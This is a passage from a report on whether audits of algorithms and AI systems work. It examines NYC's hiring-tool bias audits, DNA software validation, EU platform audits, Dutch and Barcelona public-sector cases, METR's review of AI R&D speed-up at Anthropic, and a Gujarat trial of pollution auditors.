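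Sample sizes varied widely, and no report justified them. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures, while the medical examiner tested 40 in 2021. If each mixture counts as one case, even a perfect result on 17 would be consistent with an error rate of up to 16%, compared with up to 7% for 40.

### How the wording allowed this

Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps to how the standard is written:

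- Laboratories must "address" accuracy and precision and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors. Neither verb specifies what to measure. Palm Beach's laboratory dealt with the precision of version 2.6.2 partly by citing its earlier validation of version 2.4.
- Laboratories must perform "sufficient" studies. On a permissive reading, two samples are enough.
- The factsheet explains that "limitations" are boundaries on the use of the software. The standard does not define the word or require laboratories to state any.
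- One requirement covers performance and another covers the analyst's inputs. A laboratory can meet both without measuring how a wrong input affects the error rate.
- Documentation is mandatory, but the sentence about making it useful to outsiders lacks the "shall" that marks a requirement.

A stricter clause could require the laboratory to report error rates for each number of contributors, using its own analysts' estimates, and to exclude from casework any type of sample whose error rate exceeds a limit declared beforehand. Each laboratory could still choose its own limit.

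A standard can let laboratories choose which samples to test and still require them to say which ones they intend to analyse. The usual defence of loose wording is that laboratories differ in their equipment and cases, so a detailed rule could force some of them into unsuitable tests. Jin and colleagues accept that too much detail can get in the way of good judgement. The standards board followed national rules on openness, balance and consensus when it wrote the standard. Jin and colleagues recommend involving people with opposing interests, such as defence lawyers, because the laboratories that apply a standard have reason to prefer flexibility.

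Jin and colleagues read only five of the roughly 100 such reports they estimate exist in the United States, and all five concern the same program, STRmix. They did not observe the laboratories' work, and an official assessor might interpret the requirements more strictly. Two of the five authors are forensic DNA experts who often testify in such cases, and their experience shaped the choice of standard and the practices the study focused on.

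Only Maryland's report includes a claim of compliance with ASB 018, and three of the five reports predate the standard. The study is therefore better evidence that the standard allowed what laboratories were already doing than that laboratories exploited its wording.

### What New York City requires of employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool.

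The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the ratios compare selection rates. If the tool only scores them, the ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a disparity at the score the employer uses to select applicants. In the main hiring example, suppose that half of each group scores above the overall median, 15,000 applicants from group A and 10,000 from group B. The impact ratio is then 1. But the employer interviews only applicants who score above 70, and at that threshold the ratio is 0.75. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised the median measure for a similar reason before the law took effect. They worked for Holistic AI, which later became one of the most frequent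 auditors under the law.

The rules allow other choices that can affect the result. The auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

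### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public city register. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and one of her co-authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules on hiring tools.

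About three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell what the rest used. In one case, the auditor had produced the test scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats people.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A fair tool will often produce a low ratio when an audit compares many small groups, so this does not show that half of the tools discriminate. High ratios do not show that a tool is fair either, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and several lacked it for most of them.

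To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the missing applicants in an audit to one group at a time and calculated the impact ratios if the tool had selected all of them or none. Under this assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, as many as 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed among the groups in the same way as the other applicants.

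Some reports did not follow the rules. The rules require disclosure of the date the employer first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of the audits. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 under the law's definition, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Other problems did not violate the rules. Several employers that used tools from the supplier HireVue posted reports with many identical figures, probably because the auditor had pooled the data. An applicant who reads such a report often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

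Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed auditors who worked under the law. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, the auditors had serious difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that bad actors could use the law's room for interpretation to pick favourable data. An auditor who wanted to do more than the minimum therefore depended on the client's cooperation.

### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

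Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched systematically and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices. By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them used applicant-tracking software.

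The gap between 2% and 98% is not a measure of lawbreaking, because many of those programs fall outside the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer uses it in one of three ways:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
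3. The employer uses the output to overrule a different conclusion, such as a recruiter's.

Suppose two employers buy the same hiring model and neither publishes an audit report. The first automatically rejects everyone who scores below 70, so the law requires it to have an audit. The second does not need one, because its recruiters treat the score as one of several factors and give more weight to work experience. An outsider cannot tell which employer is breaking the law without knowing how much the score counts in practice, and each employer judges that for itself. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

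A report can also be missing because the employer does not use such tools. Some New York employers avoided them because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Other reports are hard to find because employers post them in different parts of their websites.

To establish a breach, an investigator would need to see the tool's settings, the instructions to recruiters and a log of how often recruiters departed from the score. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, can demand this evidence, but applicants and researchers cannot.

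### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

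The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the method. Nobody has confirmed that all 17 were violations, but the difference suggests that the two reviewers were not applying the same test.

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department said in its defence that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to seek technical help from another city office, review bias audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools, but declined to study why complaints were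 so rare or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law and so has a business interest in stricter enforcement.

The defence about resources is plausible, but the evidence for the claim about non-compliance is weak. Most test complaints were misdirected, and rejected applicants rarely know how much a score affected the decision. The 32 companies had all published an audit, so reviewing them could not identify employers that had failed to publish a required one.

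In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. More staff could help the department find employers that have no audit, but would not make the required calculation more informative.

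Connecticut's 2026 law draws on New York's but does not require bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From October 2027, employers will have to tell people about automated tools. In a discrimination case, a court may consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias. This gives employers a reason to commission a test that would stand up in court, but people outside the company might not see the results unless there is a dispute.

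### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society.

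The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company then has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out those measures, or why it will not and what it will do instead.

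The Act deals with some weaknesses of the New York law. Coverage depends on the number of users, so a company cannot escape the audit by deciding that people make the final decisions. The Act also bars auditors who have recently sold the company other services related to the matters under audit, and it limits how long an auditor can keep the same client. According to Lam and colleagues, auditor independence is one of the few aspects of audit quality that legislators have addressed.

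The Act requires measures against risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The auditor's main difficulty is deciding what these words require, as it was for the DNA laboratories with "sufficient". To give a positive opinion with reasonable assurance, the auditor must decide, for example, how much illegal content a service can still recommend if its measures are effective. Stating that amount as a figure in the audit report would let readers dispute the decision. Without a figure, two auditors could give different opinions on the same evidence.

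### The three sets of rules compared

| | ASB 018 | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what result is acceptable | The laboratory | Nobody: the law sets a calculation but no pass mark | The law in general terms, which the auditor has to make specific |
| Who carries out the audit | The laboratory, in some cases apparently with the developer | An independent auditor engaged by the employer or the tool's supplier | An independent auditor paid by the platform |
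| What the public can see | Reports that laboratories choose to share | A summary on the employer's website | The report, without confidential parts |
| What follows a poor result | Nothing automatic, though a judge may exclude the evidence | Nothing under this law | A plan of action, and possibly a fine if the Commission finds a breach |

New York can fine employers who break the law up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a low impact ratio is not a violation. The law's defenders can reply that other laws, enforced by a separate city commission, already prohibit discrimination, and that the audit is meant to make the figures public. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody reads the figures and acts on them.

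When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of bias. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

Researchers call this "audit washing," meaning that an audit lends credibility to a system without having examined what people assume it examined. It can happen without anyone lying, since the DNA laboratories and many of the employers could truthfully say they had completed the required steps.

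Publishing the audit reports is the best protection against it in these cases. Jin and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues could identify specific faults only because they had the reports. ISO's default, which restricts the report to the parties, would have prevented both studies. According to Lam and colleagues, most auditors of algorithms do not publish their results, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

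It is harder to judge from the reports whether an audit is affected by who pays for it. In New York, as under the EU Act, the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and trials in other industries have tested how much that matters. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor in New York gives tools a "pass" on various standards, sometimes when the demographic group of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor's clients may all have had good tools, or those with poor results may have fixed or abandoned their tools before publishing anything.

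A register could help distinguish these explanations. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before they start using a tool, and that the agency keep every version public. If employers also had to register each audit when they commissioned it, the agency would know how many audits were commissioned but never filed.

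## Case reports of audits of public and commercial systems

In New York, the law specifies what auditors must calculate. The investigators in the five cases below had more freedom to choose their criteria and evidence, so their reports show more about which faults an audit can find and which it leaves unresolved.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks how the Dutch central government spends money and carries out its policies. The government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms, so in 2021 the Court wrote one in consultation with government organisations. It then audited nine algorithms in use at public bodies. The Court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

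The Court's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), explains how the auditors reached these verdicts. The requirements cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical principles built into all four. For each listed risk, the auditors asked the organisation how it limited the risk and which documents supported its answer. They also interviewed staff. At least two auditors rated every safeguard, and the organisation could respond before the rating became final. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk unless the context or other measures reduced it. An algorithm failed if even one high risk remained on an important point.

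Most of the failures concerned governance and IT:

- Six organisations did not know whether only the right staff could reach the algorithm and its data, or change the code. For the bodies that handle rent allowances, state pensions and COVID-19 support for businesses, this was the main reason for failing.
- The National Office for Identity Data and the justice ministry's migration department had outsourced their algorithms without recording who was responsible for what.
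- The identity office and the police had not written a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the privacy risks to the people whose data a system uses.

Most of the failures that concerned the model were missing checks. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely, although it learns from past records, which may reflect heavier policing of certain neighbourhoods. The identity office did not know which features its supplier's software used to judge passport photos, so it could not find out whether the software rejected photos of some nationalities more often than others.

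The auditors also found that organisations often took the absence of error messages as proof that their software had processed everybody, instead of comparing the algorithm's inputs with its outputs.

The audit could not establish whether any of the nine algorithms treated groups unequally. Most of the organisations had not checked, and the auditors themselves assessed safeguards instead of comparing results between groups. The Court concluded only that it could not rule out bias.

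The Court deliberately picked algorithms it considered risky, so the score of three passes out of nine is not an estimate for Dutch government as a whole. The score is also weak evidence about machine learning, because the Court classified only the police system as a learning algorithm. Seven of the nine were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply rules from the law, and these seven included all three that passed.

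### The response to the Dutch audit

The State Secretary for Digitisation asked the ministries' technology and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could responsibly stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems, and accepted their assurance that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being. Several organisations, however, disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

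The dispute with the police was partly about the audit criteria. The Court had applied the EU's general data protection law, but a separate Dutch law governs police data. The police did not think the Dutch law required an impact assessment for their system, according to answers to parliamentary questions published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022). If they were right, the Court had faulted them under a rule that did not apply.

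The missing bias checks were a problem under either law. In an earlier answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the minister said the police had been told to tighten their procedures for recording such checks.

In May 2026 the Court reported on another police system, iTrechter, which searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its yearly audit of the justice ministry, used the same framework to assess 48 risks and found that the police had at least partly controlled most of them. A prosecutor must approve each search profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year.

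But the police had again not written an impact assessment, which the Court considered legally required in this case. They also did not track what happened after alerts were sent to the motorway team that the auditors studied, so nobody could say how many alerts officers had acted on or how many of those had led to a result. The audit does not show whether the police repaired the system that failed in 2022, because iTrechter is a different system.

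The Court can examine only a small share of the systems in use. It audits three algorithms a year, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, 120 of them in regular use. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that around half of the 433 had no proper risk assessment. At three audits a year, the Court would need 40 years to audit the 120 systems in regular use.

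The organisations' own risk ratings are an unreliable guide to which systems the Algemene Rekenkamer should audit. The organisations rated 30 systems as high-risk, but the Algemene Rekenkamer points out that they have an incentive to choose a lower rating to avoid the strict requirements of the EU AI Act.

### Students selected for fraud checks

The nine algorithms audited in 2022 did not include one that DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, had introduced in 2012. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO visited some of them to check that they lived where they said they did. It used a risk profile to help decide whom to visit, which gave higher scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents.

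In June 2023, the broadcaster NOS and the investigative platform Investico reported that nearly all the students in the fraud cases lawyers had told them about had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those accused, so this was a reason to investigate but did not prove unequal treatment. The education minister suspended the use of the profile.

DUO had no data on students' origins, so Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, worked with the national statistics office, which could match DUO's records to its own population data and release group totals without identifying anyone. In an addendum to *Preventing Prejudice* (2024), Algorithm Audit reported that students with a non-European migration background were more likely than students of Dutch origin to receive a high risk score and to be picked for a visit.

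The profile did not use origin, but it did use vocational education and living near one's parents, which are more common among these students. Under equal-treatment law, a neutral rule that disadvantages one group needs an objective justification. The government accepted that DUO had discriminated indirectly and apologised in March 2024.

The criterion concerned who was selected and whether DUO could justify its choice. Both can be checked from records, so the analysis did not require ground truth about who had cheated. Without that ground truth, it could not determine whether any particular student had lied about an address. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, so the redress did not depend on determining whether each of them had lied.

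The data needed to detect the disparity had existed for years, but no one had both a reason to combine the two sets of records and permission to do so.

### Amsterdam's model before and during use

Amsterdam wanted a model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look for possible fraud or error. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), published by *MIT Technology Review* with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how the city prepared. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and tested the model for bias in advance.

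The main criterion was how often the model flagged people who had done nothing wrong. Fairness measures can conflict, so the city had to decide which one mattered most. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the difference largely disappeared in their tests.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also showed no clear advantage over the city's caseworkers, and the city ended the project.

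The result is discouraging for the use of pre-deployment audits to predict how a model will behave in use. The city had more information about its model than most outside auditors get, but it did not foresee which groups the model would disadvantage. One likely reason is that the developers trained and corrected the model on past investigations, while the pilot covered new applications, and a correction that balances the errors in one set of people may not balance them in another.

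Chance may also have contributed, because the model flagged only some of the 1,600 applicants, which left few wrongful flags to compare by nationality and by gender. The pilot's results justified stopping, but it was too short to measure precisely how unfair the model would have been in permanent use.

The checks before deployment were still useful because they exposed a real disparity in the first version. The pilot then revealed what those checks had missed, while the model was still handling a limited number of applications. Aránguiz Villagrán's guide recommends this order, with an audit at the end of a pilot and before wider use.

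Decisions can still be biased after a model is stopped, because caseworkers can also discriminate. The Algemene Rekenkamer makes this point about Dutch government in general, and adds that an organisation that switches off a risk model needs more staff to do the same checks. Amsterdam's pilot does not establish whether applicants are treated more fairly without Smart Check.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

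Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, matches jobseekers with employers' vacancies. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Galdón-Clavell works for the auditing firm Eticas and also wrote the European Data Protection Board's audit checklist.

The audit divides the path to a job into seven stages:

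1. An employer sends the agency a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst runs a search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the decision.

The main criterion was an impact ratio of at least 0.8, which Galdón-Clavell treats as a benchmark because EU and Spanish law set no such figure. Measured from one end of the path to the other, the system looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which works out at an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists gave a different picture:

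| Type of vacancy | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly for jobs with better pay and longer hours. The agency also matched them to vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than men's, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose between matching and shortlisting.

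The records contained no candidates over 55, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Older people may not have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex, but the agency kept no record of when they did so.

The significance tests treat the records as independent, but the same person can appear in many records, so the true uncertainty is greater than the tests suggest. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. That is possible only if many records fall outside those bands, so the salary analysis covers only part of the data. Gender was missing from 24% of records. The finding that non-binary candidates were shortlisted less than a third as often as men is based on 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist.

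### Findings at the model and findings along the path

The contrast between the hiring figures and the shortlists does not quite show what an audit limited to the model would miss, although Galdón-Clavell presents it as evidence of this. The study compares a coarse measurement of the whole hiring process with finer measurements of its parts. The hiring figures already include the choices of analysts and employers, and nobody tested TalentClue separately because its supplier did not disclose the matching method to the agency or the auditors.

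The case is good evidence that an overall figure can hide disparities at particular stages and in particular kinds of job. The hiring figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the agency does not systematically collect data on employers' decisions after they receive a shortlist.

Mapping the path also exposed faults that testing the platform could not have found. Analysts did not record their keywords or their reasons for rejecting candidates, and the agency could see only the candidates TalentClue returned. So the agency could not have noticed if analysts had favoured men or if the platform had ranked women lower.

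The audit could not determine whether the disparities came from the mix of candidates, the platform, the analysts or a combination of them. The data contained nothing on qualifications, skills or experience, so the auditors could not compare equally qualified men and women. An auditor with access to TalentClue could have run paired tests to isolate the platform's effect, and a log of keywords would have helped isolate the analysts' effect.

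The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a finding from 2017 would have been out of date by 2022. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which would narrow the gap even if the relative difference stayed the same. But the gap fell faster than the overall rate, from roughly a third of it to a seventh.

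Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies record search terms, demand access to suppliers' evaluations when they buy a system, and monitor fairness continuously. Continuous monitoring would have revealed the changes between 2017 and 2022, though it would also create work for firms like Eticas. The study reports no changes that Barcelona Activa made in response.

### How common the wider scope is

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on audits that examine more than the model. They started from the aerospace industry, where separate audits check how the parts of an aircraft work together, because parts that each pass their own tests can still fail in combination. Their searches found 4,259 documents on AI auditing, 58 of which met their criteria.

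The 58 documents consider three kinds of connection:

- Between the parts of one system, for example whether a hospital's software passes patient records to a diagnostic model in the right format.
- Between a system and its surroundings, for example how doctors use the model's recommendations when they decide whom to treat first.
- Between several AI systems, for example when one company's language model summarises records for another company's risk model.

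The Barcelona audit covers the second kind most thoroughly. It could not cover the first because the auditors had no access to TalentClue's internal workings.

The 58 documents do not measure how common such audits are in practice. The total of 4,259 includes more than 1,400 duplicates, as well as papers unrelated to AI audits. The searches ended in November 2024, covered only English and relied mainly on academic databases, so they would miss most audits that companies commission and keep private.

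About two-thirds of the 58 documents propose a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Most of the audits lack an independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Only about a quarter discuss outside suppliers' involvement, even though the supplier often holds the information needed to audit the whole system. Seven of the documents concern hiring.

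An audit whose title refers to systems may examine only the models. Davis and colleagues point to an audit of "systems" for classifying skin cancer that measured only the models' accuracy. They also cite a count of measures for evaluating AI responsibly, in which more than 57% applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. This count is better evidence than the 58 documents are that evaluating the full system is rare, at least among published methods.

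A narrow scope is sometimes sensible, because a wider audit requires more organisations to cooperate and makes it harder to identify which part of the process caused a disparity. An employer choosing between two hiring models needs a direct comparison of the models, but an applicant who wants to know whether people like them get a fair chance needs evidence about the whole hiring process.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

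The evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If progress becomes much faster, a company has less time to find and correct dangerous behaviour in one model before it builds the next. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such a speed-up, which applies if the company either observes or expects one.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It cautiously attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration.

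METR needed internal access to reach this finding. An outsider can test a company's released models, but those tests do not show how its researchers work or how much of their progress depends on AI. Without this access, METR could have checked whether the August report was internally consistent, but not whether it matched the company's data.

Readers of the assessment saw less than METR did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since a description of what speeds up AI research is useful to anyone who does it. But outsiders therefore cannot redo the estimate, whereas Gerchick and colleagues could redo the impact ratios in New York. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and the company under assessment decided what they could see. A second evaluator with the same access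 could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

The assessment does not fully establish what caused the speed-up, because nobody can rerun the same months of research without AI to see how fast Anthropic would have gone. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and progress may differ on tasks that are harder to score.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The statement therefore does not confirm METR's estimate, and the timing alone does not prove that METR's work prompted it.

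### Why case reports cannot give a miss rate

A case report can show that a fault existed and that someone with suitable evidence could find it. The DUO case shows that group totals can reveal indirect discrimination by a profile that never uses origin. An auditor of a similar profile can use the same method, and an agency can no longer claim that such a disparity cannot be detected.

We cannot learn from case reports how often audits miss faults. Journalists and researchers write about systems in which somebody found a problem, and when an audit misses a fault, its report looks the same as one on a sound system. The three Dutch algorithms that passed in 2022 may all be harmless, or one of them may have a defect that the Court's questions did not cover.

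Two teams that audited the same system separately could roughly estimate how many faults both had missed. Suppose the first team finds ten faults and the second finds eight, including four that the first team also found. The second team has then found 40% of the first team's faults. If it also found 40% of all the faults, the system has about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain undiscovered.

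The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. But both teams would probably find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones, so their lists would overlap more and the estimate of undiscovered faults would be too low. In Barcelona, for example, two teams with the same records would both have lacked data on qualifications, so neither could have found a fault that only those data would reveal.

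## Trials and long-run studies of audits in other industries

Research on factories in India provides good evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, because researchers could compare auditors' pollution readings with independent measurements of the same pollution.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

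The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. This suggests that some auditors did not take all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them in a treatment group. Four things changed for these plants:

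- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

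The other plants kept the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The table gives approximate shares for eight pollutants, calculated from the trial's estimates.

| | Within the limit, according to the auditor | Within the limit, according to the backcheck | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
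| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the usual system, many false readings were just below the limit. For particles in chimney gas, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Readings just below the limit probably attract less attention than suspiciously low ones.

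Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the reformed system. The change therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the treatment group.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, excluding those also in a separate trial of more frequent inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. One common measure of water pollution had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre. Its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, so a drop of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams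 per litre.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear effect on air pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the plants that cleaned up most started far above the limit and often stayed above it. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group also affect the estimated reduction, which falls from 0.21 to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

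The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

New York has no such penalty for a low impact ratio. If the city introduced the Gujarat reforms, audits of hiring tools might become more accurate without giving employers much reason to change the tools.

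### Which parts of the reform can be separated

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. With only 473 plants, testing each part separately would not have produced useful estimates.

They also expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money and continue to invent readings. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks a few reports. A regulator that copies only one part therefore has little reason to expect the same result.

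The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution in the treatment group then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. But the researchers did not randomise the start of the bonus, so another change affecting those plants at the same time could have contributed.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, although the cost estimate excludes part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. They also warn that the effects could weaken after two years, for example if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

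A city could apply the full package to audits of hiring tools. It would collect a fixed fee from employers, assign the auditors and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. An auditor who did ten audits would have an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. This goes further than the rules that forbid certifiers of AI management systems from advising their clients, because employers would no longer choose their auditors.

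Researchers could also check whether published audits report an unusually large number of impact ratios just above 0.8. Such clustering would be a reason to investigate, but employers may have fixed or dropped tools with lower ratios. In Gujarat, the backchecks ruled out the equivalent explanation, that plants really were keeping their pollution just below the limit.

### Injuries before and after certification

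The pollution trial tested how accurately auditors report. Some of the best data on a separate question, whether organisations with certified management systems get better results, come from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 required processes rather than specific outcomes, so it set no maximum number of injuries.

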